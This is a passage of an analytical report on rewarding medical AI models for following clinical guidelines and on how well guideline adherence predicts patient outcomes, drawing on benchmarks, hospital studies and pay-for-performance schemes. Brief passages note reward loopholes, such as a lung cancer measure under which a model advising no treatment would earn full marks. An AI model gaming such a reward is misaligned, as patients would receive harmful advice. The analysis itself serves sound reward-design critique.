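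GUIDER was trained and tested mainly on MedGUIDE, a set of multiple-choice questions derived from cancer guidelines. Weighted accuracy is the benchmark's score for choosing the right option. A language model scored adherence by rating how well the stated steps followed the guideline's path.

| Training of Qwen3-14B | Weighted accuracy | Adherence of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
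| Imitation of correct answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| The same, then a reward for correct answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitation of answers and guideline steps | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| The same, then a reward for both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Teaching the model to imitate guideline steps raised adherence by 18 points compared with teaching it answers alone, but lowered accuracy by 14 points. GUIDER avoided that trade-off. It also beat GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable general model, which scored 70.0 and 67.2, though only GUIDER had trained on questions from the same benchmark. On RealMedQA, a set of clinical questions with answers from British guidelines, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.8 out of 5 and GUIDER scored 1.9.

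Both columns of the table measure agreement with a guideline. In MedGUIDE, the correct option is the one the cancer guideline recommends, so "accuracy" measures how often the final answer follows the guideline. MedGUIDE cannot show whether patients would do better on the recommended treatment.

The earlier *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (Tziakouri and Menolascina, 2025) made the reward for a correct answer depend more on the model's reasoning than GUIDER does. It used the American College of Radiology's Appropriateness Criteria, in which expert panels rate whether a scan is usually appropriate, may be appropriate or is usually not appropriate for a given condition. The reward multiplies a score for whether the model's rating is correct by a score for how similar its reasoning is, sentence by sentence, to the experts' written justification. A correct rating with a similarity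 of 0.1 earns 0.1, whereas GUIDER would give at least 1.

An eight-billion-parameter model was trained on about 1,800 entries covering 30 conditions and evaluated with macro F1, an accuracy score that gives the three ratings equal weight. A version rewarded only for format and correct ratings scored 33.5%. Adding summaries of the studies cited by the panels raised the score to 45.6%, and adding the reasoning reward raised it to 51.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the study summaries. The score was 44.5% on four conditions outside the training set.

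Tziakouri and Menolascina excluded cases on which the experts had not reached consensus. They probably had little choice, since a reward requires a correct answer, but the model was therefore never trained on the scans that experts find hardest to judge. MedGuideX was likewise never trained on recommendations that could not be expressed as a rule.

### Scoring free text with rubrics

Real questions to a medical assistant rarely come with answer options. Developers score free-text answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and usually have a language model check the answer against each criterion.

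AMEGA (Autonomous Medical Evaluation for Guideline Adherence) does this for guidelines explicitly. It has 20 patient cases with 135 questions and 1,337 criteria, according to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, which used it to test a method for correcting a model's answers. Each criterion carries a weight, and the grader decides only whether the answer meets it:

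> AMEGA score = 50 × (weights of the criteria met) ÷ (weights of all criteria)

Weighting the recommendations is better than counting them all equally, but the formula has no negative points. The grader is instructed to withhold credit for unsafe statements, but an answer that meets every criterion and adds one harmful suggestion that no criterion covers could still get full marks. Scores on AMEGA suggest that training on one guideline test carries over only weakly to another. GUIDER raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MedGUIDE by 30 percentage points, but raised its AMEGA score only from 17.2 to 22.3 out of 50.

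OpenAI's HealthBench covers health conversations more broadly. Clinicians wrote its criteria, which address both communication and medical content, and the language model GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets them. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, has 1,135 criteria for 525 conversations that medical professionals started.

A rubric becomes a reward when a developer trains a model on its scores. Among these methods, the clearest documented case is FaithMed, a comparison method in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*. FaithMed rewards a model's reasoning and evidence searches according to criteria that clinicians designed. GUIDER was tested on AMEGA but not trained on it, and the rewards for MedGuideX and the imaging model used neither AMEGA nor HealthBench. These cases don't show whether companies train their commercial models on such rubrics. If they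 do, a high score on the same rubric is weaker evidence of general ability.

### Google's AMIE in simulated visits

The most prominent result on guideline alignment comes from a study of AMIE, Google's experimental medical assistant. The study first appeared as a preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), and then in *Nature* in June 2026 as *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*. AMIE and 21 primary care physicians each handled 100 multi-visit scenarios. Actors played the patients, as Google notes in its announcement, and specialist physicians judged the care plans without knowing who had written them.

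AMIE's overall management reasoning was at least as good as the physicians', within the margin that the study had set. Its treatments were better aligned with guidelines at all three visits:

| | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| First visit | 89% | 75% |
| Second visit | 91% | 76% |
| Third visit | 93% | 81% |

It was also better than the physicians at choosing investigations at the first two visits. At the first visit it was better at selecting the applicable guidelines (92% to 76%), but the physicians then caught up.

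The study's design favours a system like AMIE. The researchers based the scenarios on guidance from NICE and from BMJ Best Practice, a British reference service for doctors, so a guideline covered every case. AMIE drafts its plans by retrieving guideline documents and reasoning over them. A machine that consults the guideline each time should match it more often than a doctor does, but it is still useful to know that AMIE does so over several visits while reasoning no worse overall. The study cannot show how AMIE handles patients for whom the guideline is wrong or missing, or whether its plans would have made anyone healthier. The researchers think AMIE needs more work before clinical use, according to Nature Asia (2026), and Google has since begun a nationwide study in real virtual care.

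### How independent the tests are of guidelines

HealthBench Professional should be a check on this, since its criteria come from clinicians and not directly from guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid set aside 150 criteria that concerned matters such as formatting. For each of the other 985, they used a language model, with manual checks, to look for support in a guideline or similarly authoritative document.

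| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The document does not mention it | 67 |
| The document contradicts it | 28 |
| The document notes a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 |

That is 89%, or 86% after allowing for classification errors. In clinical practice, the large American and Australian surveys found that patients received only 55% to 57% of recommended care. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that clinicians grading an abstract case defer to the documents and leave out much of what they know from experience.

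This may be right, but the comparison does not show it. The surveys counted care that patients received, which falls short when a doctor forgets something or does not write it down. Criteria describe what a model should do, so they don't include such lapses. The physicians in the AMIE study, who also worked with simulated patients, chose guideline-aligned treatments 75% to 81% of the time, which suggests that some of the gap appears whenever doctors move from real patients to hypothetical ones. A criterion can also agree with a guideline because both are correct. The audit does show that a model that follows guidelines closely will do well on HealthBench Professional, and that the test has few places where a good departure from a guideline would earn credit (at most the 28 contradictions and some of the unsupported criteria).

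Kaul and Khurshid also examined the grader, GPT-4.1. OpenAI had concluded that it agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. Kaul and Khurshid looked at 5,105 cases in HealthBench in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged whether an answer was factually accurate.

| | Both clinicians: accurate | Clinicians disagree | Both clinicians: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
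| GPT-4.1: accurate | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| GPT-4.1: inaccurate | 221 | 208 | 205 |

GPT-4.1 and both clinicians agreed in 3,380 cases, or 66.2%. If they were right in all of those, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2%, if it was wrong in all the others, to 100%, if it was right in all the others. The clinicians' average would be about 88% at the first extreme and about 79% at the second. Neither extreme is likely, but both fit the same rate of agreement, so the grader's accuracy can't be determined from agreement alone. It may be more troubling that two clinicians disagreed in a quarter of the cases (middle column) about whether an answer was factually accurate.

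Official documents can more directly cause an automated check to confirm a wrong answer. Alongside AMIE, Google's team created RxQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about medicines drawn from drug labels, and used a language model to confirm the answers against the same labels. Kaul and Khurshid tested this check on a published case in which ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, had resolved a woman's recurrent pancreatitis. The label does not cover that use, and the check confirmed "ineffective" as the correct answer. When they added the case report, the same model answered that the drug was effective with low certainty, which is about what one successful case supports. Pharmacists also review RxQA's questions, and a single example cannot show how often such errors get through.

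Few other tests use patient outcomes, which could reveal such errors. Kaul and Khurshid found that, of 789 studies evaluating language models on treatment decisions, 303 used guidelines as the correct answer and 399 used human opinion. Only 51 used what had happened to real patients, and four of those drew on randomised trials. Kaul and Khurshid propose training and testing models on treatment outcomes.

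### What enters the rewards and what never does

The rewards for MedGuideX, GUIDER and the imaging model all depend on whether the final answer agrees with the guideline. GUIDER and the imaging model add a measure of how far the stated reasoning resembles the guideline's or the experts' own. MedGuideX also checks the format. Several things that matter to a patient have no place in any of the three:

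- The strength of the evidence. The language model that extracted recommendations for MedGuideX noted the evidence grade where the guideline gave one, but a matching answer earns 1 whether the rule rests on large trials or on a committee's opinion. The old advice to start beta-blockers before surgery would have earned as much as aspirin after a heart attack.
- The harm that a mistake would do. Leaving out a routine follow-up test and prescribing a drug to which the patient is allergic both score 0.
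- The patient's wishes, unless the guideline happens to make them one of its conditions.
- Whether a doctor or patient would follow the advice.
- What happens to the patient afterwards.

Developers could add some of this without new data, for example by multiplying the reward by a weight for the evidence grade or by having clinicians set larger penalties for dangerous errors. Adding outcomes would require new data, because the patients in MedGuideX are sampled combinations of values and have no later health to record.

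## How well guideline adherence predicts patient outcomes

The rewards described above contain no patient outcomes, so a model trained on them can improve patients' health only if following guidelines improves it. Health services researchers have studied the link between adherence and outcomes mainly in American hospitals, and mainly for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Some have tested whether hospitals with higher adherence scores have fewer deaths, and others have tested whether patients who received more of the recommended care did better.

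### Comparisons between hospitals

Bradley, Herrin and colleagues (2006), in *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction*, compared 962 hospitals' scores on the official heart attack measures with the share of their older patients who died within 30 days, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The measures covered aspirin, beta-blockers, ACE inhibitors, advice on stopping smoking and the time taken to restore blood flow to the heart. Together they explained 6.0% of the variation in mortality between hospitals, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24 (the square root of 0.06), so a hospital's scores predicted its death rate only weakly.

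Rachel Werner and Eric Bradlow studied a larger sample of 3,657 hospitals in *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (2006). For each of the ten measures then published by Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, they compared hospitals at the 75th percentile with hospitals at the 25th. *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care* (Werner, Bradlow and Asch, 2008) summarises the results. For heart attacks, mortality at the higher-scoring hospitals was 0.6 percentage points lower at 30 days and 1.2 points lower at one year. Hospitals that did well on all five heart attack measures had 30-day mortality 1.1 points lower than those that did badly on all five. The equivalent gap was 0.3 points for pneumonia and was not significant for heart failure.

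The Commonwealth Fund describes a Harvard study of the same three conditions in which patients at high-scoring hospitals had 7% to 15% lower odds of death. If 15% of patients die at low-scoring hospitals, this is a drop of about 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, which is more than Werner and Bradlow found, but not enormously more.

The best-known positive result comes from CRUSADE, a quality improvement registry for the most common kind of acute coronary syndrome. In *Association Between Hospital Process Performance and Outcomes*, Peterson, Roe and colleagues analysed 64,775 patients at 350 hospitals and scored the hospitals on their use of nine class I treatments. The share of patients who died before discharge was 6.31% in the quarter of hospitals with the lowest adherence (a median of 63%) and 4.15% in the quarter with the highest (82%). The unadjusted odds of death were 36% lower at the high-adherence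 hospitals, but their patients were also somewhat younger and healthier. After adjustment, the odds were 19% lower, with a confidence interval from 3% to 32%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in adherence was associated with about 10% lower odds of death.

Peterson and colleagues concluded that their results support using adherence scores to assess hospitals. Later the same year, in the same journal, Bradley and colleagues concluded that such scores capture only a small part of the variation in mortality. Their results differed much less than their conclusions. The correlation between overall adherence and mortality in Peterson's CRUSADE data was −0.30, which amounts to 9% of the variation, compared with 6% in Bradley's study. Both conclusions can be right, because hospitals' death rates differ mostly for reasons unrelated to measured adherence, but one fewer death per hundred patients is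 still well worth having if adherence causes it.

Results for other conditions and countries are more mixed. Ngantcha, Le-Pogam and colleagues (2017), in *Hospital quality measures*, cite a review of 36 studies that examined 51 relationships between process measures and mortality. Better performance on the process measure went with lower mortality in 51% of these relationships and higher mortality in 18%, with no association in the other 31%. In their own study of French hospitals, only two of five process measures had a significant link with mortality. The link between process and outcomes looks even weaker in surgery. Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues (2021), in *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators*, count the significant associations in earlier studies of surgical measures: 1 of 21, 1 of 16 and 2 of 3 in the United States, and 1 of 18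 in the Netherlands.

### Comparisons between patients

The link often looks stronger when researchers follow individual patients. In the ACOVE study of vulnerable older people, patients lived longer if their care had met more of the targets, according to *Paying for Performance in Population Health*. Kahn, Adams and colleagues (2007) studied people with chronic diseases outside hospital. Having a care score in the highest quarter rather than the lowest was associated with a physical health score about 10% better, according to Healthcare Economist's *Ambulatory process of care and quality of life outcomes* (2007).

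Shahian, Meyer and colleagues (2012), in *Association of National Hospital Quality Measure adherence with long-term mortality and readmissions*, followed patients from one large Boston hospital for at least a year and found a different pattern for each disease:

- **Heart attack:** Patients who received less than half of the recommended care had clearly worse survival. Those who received 50–99% of it did as well as those who received all of it.
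- **Pneumonia:** The pattern was the same, but the only individual measure with a significant link to survival was the timing of blood cultures.
- **Heart failure:** Patients who received less than half of the recommended care survived best, and those who received 50–99% survived worst.

According to Shahian and colleagues' summary of OPTIMIZE-HF, a large heart failure registry, the official heart failure measures taken together did not predict mortality, although patients who left hospital with an ACE inhibitor or a related drug had fewer deaths and readmissions over the next two to three months. So did patients who left with a beta-blocker, which was not one of the official measures.

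Arithmetic explains much of the difference between studies that compare patients and studies that compare hospitals. Suppose a treatment lowers a patient's risk of death from 10% to 8%. A comparison of treated and untreated patients should find a gap of two points. But a hospital that treats 95% of eligible patients will have a death rate of 8.1%, and one that treats 85% will have a rate of 8.3%. Differences in staffing, surgical skill or the patients themselves can easily hide that 0.2-point gap. Salampessy and colleagues warn against assuming that a result for hospitals holds for patients, or the reverse, an error called aggregation bias. A treatment shown to help patients in a trial may still help them even if studies find no link between its use and outcomes across hospitals, and measuring its use may not identify the good hospitals.

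Comparisons between patients are also biased, because doctors tend to give less treatment to the sickest patients, so the treated group would often have done better anyway. Comparing whole hospitals removes some of this bias, because every hospital has some patients who are too frail to treat.

Cancer care shows how far the two levels can diverge. Nussbaum, Rushing and colleagues (2021), in *Hospital‐level compliance with the commission on cancer's quality of care measures*, tested eight accreditation measures for American cancer hospitals in 768,969 cases from 1,323 hospitals. The table gives adjusted hazard ratios, meaning the death rate in one group divided by the death rate in the other. A ratio below 1 means the death rate was lower with adherence.

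| Measure | Adherent patients against others | Top quarter of hospitals against bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy after breast-conserving surgery | 0.51 | 1.06 |
| Hormone therapy for breast cancer | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| Radiotherapy after mastectomy | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| At least 12 lymph nodes examined, colon cancer | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| At least 15 lymph nodes examined, stomach cancer | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Chemotherapy and radiation for rectal cancer | 0.91 | 0.99 |
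| Chemotherapy with lung cancer surgery | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| No surgery as first treatment, certain lung cancers | 1.75 | 1.14 |

Nussbaum and colleagues report six measures on which adherent patients survived longer. Only the two lymph node measures also distinguished hospitals with better survival from those with worse survival. The radiotherapy result in the first row is the most striking. If radiotherapy halved the death rate, hospitals that gave it more often should have had at least slightly better survival, unless hospitals barely differed in how often they gave it. Women well enough for radiotherapy were probably going to live longer anyway. Nussbaum and colleagues do not believe that the breast cancer treatments are ineffective, and suspect that differences in how hospitals report their data blur the comparison.

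### Direct and marker effects

Even a strong, well-adjusted link between adherence and mortality can arise in two ways. The measured treatment may save lives (the direct effect), or hospitals that give it reliably may also do other, unmeasured things well (the marker effect).

To see how these combine, suppose a hospital's death rate M depends on its adherence A and on the quality U of everything that nobody measures:

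> M = c − d·A − u·U

Here c is a constant, d is the number of points by which mortality falls for each extra point of adherence, and u is the same for unmeasured quality. Suppose also that hospitals with one more point of adherence have, on average, k more points of unmeasured quality. If two hospitals are one point of adherence apart, their death rates will then differ on average by

> observed slope = d + u·k = direct effect + marker effect

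In an invented example, the treatment above prevents two deaths for every 100 patients who receive it, so d is 0.02. Hospitals with 10 more points of adherence also have 5 more points of unmeasured quality (k = 0.5), and each point of quality lowers mortality by 0.08 points (u = 0.08).

| | Fall in mortality for 10 more points of adherence |
|---|---|
| Direct effect: 10 × 0.02 | 0.2 points |
| Marker effect: 5 × 0.08 | 0.4 points |
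| What a researcher sees when comparing hospitals | 0.6 points |
| What a hospital gains by raising adherence and nothing else | 0.2 points |

The observed mortality difference of 0.6 percentage points is close to the association in CRUSADE. A health minister who attributed the whole difference to adherence would expect adherence to prevent 60 deaths among 10,000 patients, but it would prevent only 20.

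Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008), in *Does hospital performance on process measures directly measure high quality care*, compared the observed differences in one-year mortality across 3,657 hospitals with the differences expected from the clinical studies behind each measure. For most of the heart attack measures, the observed difference was about three times the expected one. The difference for pneumonia was also larger than expected, and the one for heart failure was not statistically significant. They concluded that the measures reflect care that helps patients directly, but that the effects of unmeasured factors are generally larger.

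Unmeasured quality of care probably doesn't explain the whole factor of three. The mortality figures came from Medicare's billing records, and VA HSR&D, the research service of the American veterans' health system, cautions that such records may under-report patients' other illnesses. If healthier patients tended to go to high-adherence hospitals, that would also widen the observed gap. Bradley and colleagues also found correlations of at least 0.40 between hospitals' use of each heart attack drug and their use of the others. Part of aspirin's marker effect is therefore the direct effect of beta-blockers, and a hospital that improved on every measure at once would gain that part of the benefit.

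CRUSADE has more direct evidence of a marker effect. Of its nine treatments, clopidogrel, an anti-clotting drug, prescribed at discharge had the strongest correlation with low in-hospital mortality (−0.36). Peterson and colleagues scored discharge drugs only in patients who left hospital alive, so these prescriptions cannot have prevented deaths in hospital. They suggest that hospitals quick to adopt new drugs are also good at putting other evidence into practice. Duke Health's press release *Heart Attack Patients Do Better at Hospitals Following Guidelines* (2006) said that adherence "saves lives", but also quoted Peterson as saying that it may be a marker for a hospital's overall culture.

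If an AI system is trained on adherence alone, only the direct effect of adherence on outcomes is reliable. Training raises adherence (A) but gives no particular reason for U to rise with it. In a hospital, U includes how soon a nurse notices that a patient is getting worse. In an AI assistant, it might include noticing an odd detail in the case description or asking a question that changes the diagnosis. Among models that have not been trained on guidelines, those with higher adherence are probably better at these things too, since both depend on general ability. Training on the adherence score can weaken that connection. GUIDER, for example, improved far more on the cancer guideline test it trained on than on AMEGA. Schemes that paid hospitals for adherence, and a trial of an AI assistant in Kenya that recorded both care and outcomes, test more directly what happens when someone deliberately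 raises the score.

### A measure that counted untreated patients as adherent

The last row of the cancer table has a different problem. The measure applies to patients whose lung cancer appears to have spread to lymph nodes in the middle of the chest but not to distant organs. National guidelines recommend starting with chemotherapy, alone or with radiation, and considering surgery afterwards if the tumour is operable. The accrediting body turned this into a simple check:

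> adherent = surgery was not the first treatment

Nussbaum and colleagues studied a measure that counts patients as adherent if they receive chemotherapy first or receive no treatment. The untreated group made up 16.4% of all eligible patients. Two years after diagnosis, 36.7% of adherent patients were alive, compared with 62.7% of non-adherent patients. The hospitals with the highest adherence had a death rate 14% higher than those with the lowest.

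The definition explains only part of the gap. Even if a fifth of the adherent patients had gone untreated and all of them had died within two years, survival among the rest would have been about 46%, still far below 62.7%. Selection probably explains most of the remaining gap, because surgeons operate on patients who are fit enough and whose tumours look removable, and only 7.1% of adherent patients ever had their tumour removed. The figures therefore do not show that surgery should come first.

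A sound recommendation can be turned into a bad measure. Here the guideline recommends chemotherapy, but the measure checks only that clinicians avoid what the guideline advises against, so giving no treatment also passes. Hospital staff are unlikely to withhold chemotherapy because of this loophole, since they know what the measure is for. But if the same check were used as a reward in training, a model that advised no treatment would get full marks, and the reward would not favor chemotherapy.

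### Low variation, ceiling effects and confounding

Some of the weak results reflect the hospitals and the data, and would appear even if the treatments worked well. A measure can explain differences in mortality only if hospitals differ on it. Doyle, Graves and Gruber, in *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality*, tracked seven process measures at 3,027 American hospitals. The average score rose from 73.2 in 2005 to 97.8 in 2015, and the standard deviation fell from 10.4 to 2.4. If we apply the direct effect from the invented example, mortality in 2005 would have been about 0.4 points lower at a hospital one standard deviation above average than at a hospital one standard deviation below. By 2015 the gap would have been 0.1 points, even though the treatment worked just as well. A low percentage of explained variation is therefore poor evidence that a treatment doesn't matter.

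This objection applies less to the early studies. Bradley and colleagues used data from 2002 and 2003, before scores clustered near the top, and adherence in CRUSADE varied widely.

Poor adjustment for patients' health is a more serious concern because it can bias results in either direction. Treated patients may be healthier than untreated ones, which makes care look better than it is. But people with more severe chronic disease see doctors more often and so have more chances to receive recommended care, which makes that care look useless or harmful. This kind of bias may explain the heart failure results in Boston. Shahian and colleagues adjusted for age, neighbourhood income, number of other illnesses and do-not-resuscitate orders, but they could not tell whether patients took their medicines after going home.

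Doyle and colleagues avoided the problem by using differences in which ambulance company picked patients up. In many American cities, chance largely decides which company answers an emergency call, and the companies prefer different hospitals, so similar patients from the same postcode end up in different hospitals more or less at random. In a New York study they cite, city ambulances took 64% of patients who lived near a public hospital to that hospital, compared with 29% for private non-profit ambulances. Their own main sample covered 546,700 emergency admissions between 2008 and 2012.

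In an ordinary comparison that didn't use the ambulances, a 10-point higher process score was associated with one-year mortality only 0.4 percentage points lower, against an average of 37.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. When Doyle and colleagues used the ambulances to compare similar patients, those taken to hospitals with higher process scores had lower long-term mortality. This is good evidence that the scores contain real information about hospitals and that confounding had hidden some of it.

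The ambulances assigned patients to whole hospitals, with their nurses, surgeons and equipment, so the result combines the direct and marker effects and doesn't show that raising the scores would save those lives. The mix of patients suggests that the marker effect was substantial. The seven measures concerned heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, but the sample also included people with broken hips, strokes and poisoning, who could hardly have benefited from treatments given to other patients.

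### Which measures predict best

Measures of whether patients received proven treatment in an acute emergency predict outcomes most consistently. In the Boston study, heart attack patients who did not receive aspirin or a beta-blocker on arrival were more likely to die within a year. When the analysis included deaths in hospital, patients whose blocked artery was not reopened within 90 minutes had a one-year death rate 3.6 times that of other patients, although the confidence interval was wide (1.1 to 12.3). These treatments act quickly, and a lasting benefit is plausible because a smaller area of damaged heart muscle means less heart failure later.

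Measures for chronic disease predict outcomes less well, partly because so much depends on what happens after the patient leaves. Measures of advice and paperwork are hard to interpret, because a nurse can tick the box for smoking advice after a 10-second remark. Few diagnostic tests have been through a randomised trial, as *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* points out, so nobody knows how large a direct effect to expect from doing more of them.

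The measures that best identify good hospitals can be quite different from those that save the most lives directly. In the cancer study, counting lymph nodes distinguished between hospitals better than treatments with strong support from randomised trials, such as radiotherapy for breast cancer, which did not distinguish between them at all. Trials have not established that removing more lymph nodes prolongs life, but Nussbaum and colleagues think the count works because it depends on the surgeon, the pathologist and the cancer specialist together. In the French study, the best predictor was whether staff had recorded the patient's weight within two days of admission. In the model, mortality at 60 days was about half as high at a hospital that always did this as at one that never did. Prescribing the four recommended drugs after a heart attack was not significantly linked to mortality, though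 that estimate was extremely imprecise.

Weighing patients helps staff spot malnutrition, but it can hardly halve the death rate. A patient choosing a hospital can still use it as a marker of good care, but a developer choosing a reward needs to know whether the rewarded action itself improves outcomes. An assistant that reminded every ward to record weights would make all the hospitals look like the good ones without lowering their death rates to match. An assistant that got aspirin to more heart attack patients would save some of them even if nothing else about their care improved.

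## What happened when health systems paid for adherence

Comparisons between hospitals cannot easily separate the direct effect of adherence from the marker effect. A payment scheme is a better test because it gives hospitals or doctors a reason to raise the score itself. If the score goes up and the measured care matters, patients should do better than similar patients outside the scheme. Pay-for-performance also resembles training an AI model on guidelines, because in both cases someone chooses a measurable target and rewards whatever raises it.

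### Premier and later American schemes

In 2003 Medicare invited 414 hospitals belonging to Premier, a national alliance, to join a demonstration, and 267 accepted. Premier scored them on 33 indicators covering heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, heart bypass surgery, and hip and knee replacement. For each condition, the best tenth of hospitals received a bonus of 2% of their Medicare payments for that condition, and the next tenth received 1% (*The impact of pay for performance on quality of care*). Later years brought penalties for the worst performers and rewards for improvement. *The Effect Of Pay-For-Performance In Hospitals* (Werner, Kolstad and colleagues, 2011) puts total bonuses at more than $48 million over five years, or about $36,000 per hospital per year.

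The payments raised adherence for a while. Peter Lindenauer and colleagues (2007) compared 207 of the paid hospitals with 406 that published the same scores but could not earn a bonus. After adjusting for each hospital's starting score, they attributed 2.6 to 4.1 points of improvement over two years to the payments. Werner and colleagues followed 260 of the paid hospitals for five years and matched each with three similar hospitals outside the scheme. In 2006, 56% of the paid hospitals scored at least 90%, compared with fewer than a third of the others. By 2008 the unpaid hospitals had caught up and the two groups' average scores no longer differed significantly, perhaps because publishing their scores was enough to motivate the unpaid hospitals.

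A 2012 study led by Ashish Jha looked for an effect on deaths among more than 6 million patients at 252 Premier hospitals and 3,363 hospitals that only published their scores.

| Deaths within 30 days | Premier hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| All hospitals, at the start | 12.33% | 12.40% |
| All hospitals, after six years | 11.82% | 11.74% |
| Poor performers, at the start | 15.12% | 14.73% |
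| Poor performers, after six years | 13.37% | 13.21% |

Payment made no detectable difference to mortality, even for heart attacks and bypass surgery, where death rates counted towards the bonus. The paid hospitals had volunteered, and *Testing the Incentive Power of Pay for Performance* (Irshad, Janko and Koshy, 2013) points out that 90% of them were private non-profits, against 61% of the comparison group. This probably matters little, because the two groups began with almost the same mortality.

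The result rules out a large, lasting benefit but is much weaker evidence against a small one. If a treatment prevents two deaths for every 100 patients who receive it, as in the earlier example, raising adherence by four percentage points would lower mortality by 0.08 points. The confidence interval for the final difference between the groups runs from 0.30 points in Premier's favour to 0.46 points against it, so even a study of 6 million patients could not have detected an effect that small. The paid hospitals had also lost their lead in adherence by 2008, so there was little reason to expect a lead in survival a year later.

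Medicare nevertheless extended the idea to most American hospitals, and the results were similar. *Measuring the State Dependence Effect in Hospital Payment Adjustment* reports that, across 4,267 hospitals, mortality fell almost equally in those eligible for the national scheme and the 1,348 that were not. Healthcare Dive reports a comparison of 214 Premier hospitals with 975 that came under incentives years later. By the end of 2013, the two groups did not differ significantly in process scores or mortality. *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs* examined three national schemes together, using data from 14 states, and found no consistent improvement.

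Medicare can raise or lower individual doctors' fees by up to 9% through the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS). Amelia Bond and colleagues (2022) compared the 2019 MIPS scores of about 80,000 primary care doctors with the care and health of their patients. Low-scoring doctors did worse on some process measures and better on others. About 19% of low-scoring doctors were in the top fifth for patient outcomes, and 21% of high-scoring doctors were in the bottom fifth. Both figures are close to the 20% expected if scores were unrelated to outcomes. The study compared doctors at one point in time, so it cannot show what MIPS caused, but it suggests that the bonuses often went to the wrong doctors. Doctors choose most of the quality measures that count towards their own score, which probably makes the score less informative.

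### England's hospital scheme

In October 2008 all 24 eligible hospital organisations in north-west England joined Advancing Quality, a scheme modelled on Premier. In the first year, the top quarter received a bonus of 4% of their income for the conditions it covered, and the next quarter received 2%. Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives*, report that £3.2 million a year was at stake, or about £130,000 per hospital. Executives agreed to pass the bonuses on to the clinical teams that had earned them. The hospitals also received training and software, and recruited specialist nurses to teach staff about the measures.

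Sutton, Nikolova and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced mortality with hospital pay for performance in England*, estimated that the scheme did lower overall 30-day mortality for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, by 1.3 percentage points over its first 18 months. This equals 890 fewer deaths (confidence interval 260 to 1,500). Mortality fell most for pneumonia, by 1.9 points, and the changes for the other two conditions were not significant on their own.

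The method behind this estimate is called difference-in-differences. The simplest version takes the change in mortality in the north-west and subtracts the change in the rest of England over the same period. Sutton and colleagues went a step further and also subtracted the corresponding figure for six conditions that the scheme did not cover:

> effect = (north-west change − change elsewhere, paid conditions) − (north-west change − change elsewhere, unpaid conditions)

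Britteon and colleagues found that, relative to the rest of England, mortality fell by 0.88 points for conditions covered by the scheme and rose by 0.39 points for conditions it did not cover. The headline improvement of 1.27 points is the difference between these two changes, so almost a third of it seems to have come from other patients doing worse. Subtracting that deterioration is correct if something unrelated to the scheme was raising mortality in the region. But if hospitals moved staff and attention from those patients to patients whose care earned bonuses, the deterioration is a harm that the calculation counts as a benefit. The 0.39-point rise was not statistically significant, so it may also have been chance.

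Difference-in-differences depends on an assumption that nobody can fully test, namely that mortality in the two places would have moved in parallel without the scheme. Kreif, Grieve and colleagues (2015), in *Examination of the Synthetic Control Method for Evaluating Health Policies*, doubted this because the two lines did not look parallel even before 2008. They re-analysed the data with a method that builds a better comparison group. It gives each untreated hospital a weight, chosen so that the weighted average reproduces the treated group's history before the scheme as closely as possible. That average, the synthetic control, then stands in for what would have happened without the scheme:

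> estimated effect in year t = Y(treated, t) − Σ wⱼ · Y(untreated j, t), where every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ wⱼ = 1

Y is the death rate and wⱼ is the weight on untreated hospital j. The weights stay fixed once the scheme begins.

| Change in mortality, first 18 months | Paid conditions | Unpaid conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary difference-in-differences | −0.88 points | +0.39 points (not significant) |
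| Synthetic control | −0.45 points (not significant) | +0.90 points |

The better-matched comparison halves the estimated benefit and more than doubles the apparent harm. It isn't decisive, because synthetic controls can mislead when they have little history to match, and this one had only six quarters.

The early benefit did not last. Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term effect of hospital pay for performance on mortality in England*, followed the hospitals for another two years. Mortality for the conditions covered by the payments kept falling in the north-west, but it fell by 0.7 percentage points more elsewhere. After 42 months the remaining advantage was 0.1 points, with a confidence interval from 0.6 points better to 0.3 points worse. Adherence kept improving throughout, although according to ECRI's *Decreases in 30-Day Inpatient Mortality Not Sustained in Pay-for-Performance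 Study* (2014) the improvement slowed, and for heart attacks it levelled off near the top of the scale. The early gain may have been partly an artefact, or other hospitals may have caught up, as they did with Premier. The scheme had also changed in April 2010, from paying bonuses to withholding income until hospitals met a target.

Mortality for the unpaid conditions fell by 1.2 points more in the north-west than elsewhere during this later period. Britteon and colleagues offer a way to reconcile this with the earlier rise. They linked emergency patients who had any of 50 unpaid conditions to the doctors responsible for them. Among patients whose doctors treated nobody with a paid condition, mortality rose by 0.32 points compared with other regions. For each additional paid-condition patient a doctor treated per quarter, mortality among the doctor's other patients was 0.008 points lower.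 The two effects would cancel out at about 40 such patients a quarter. Hospitals apparently diverted resources from unpaid care, while doctors who worked under the incentives learned something useful for all their patients.

### The Quality and Outcomes Framework

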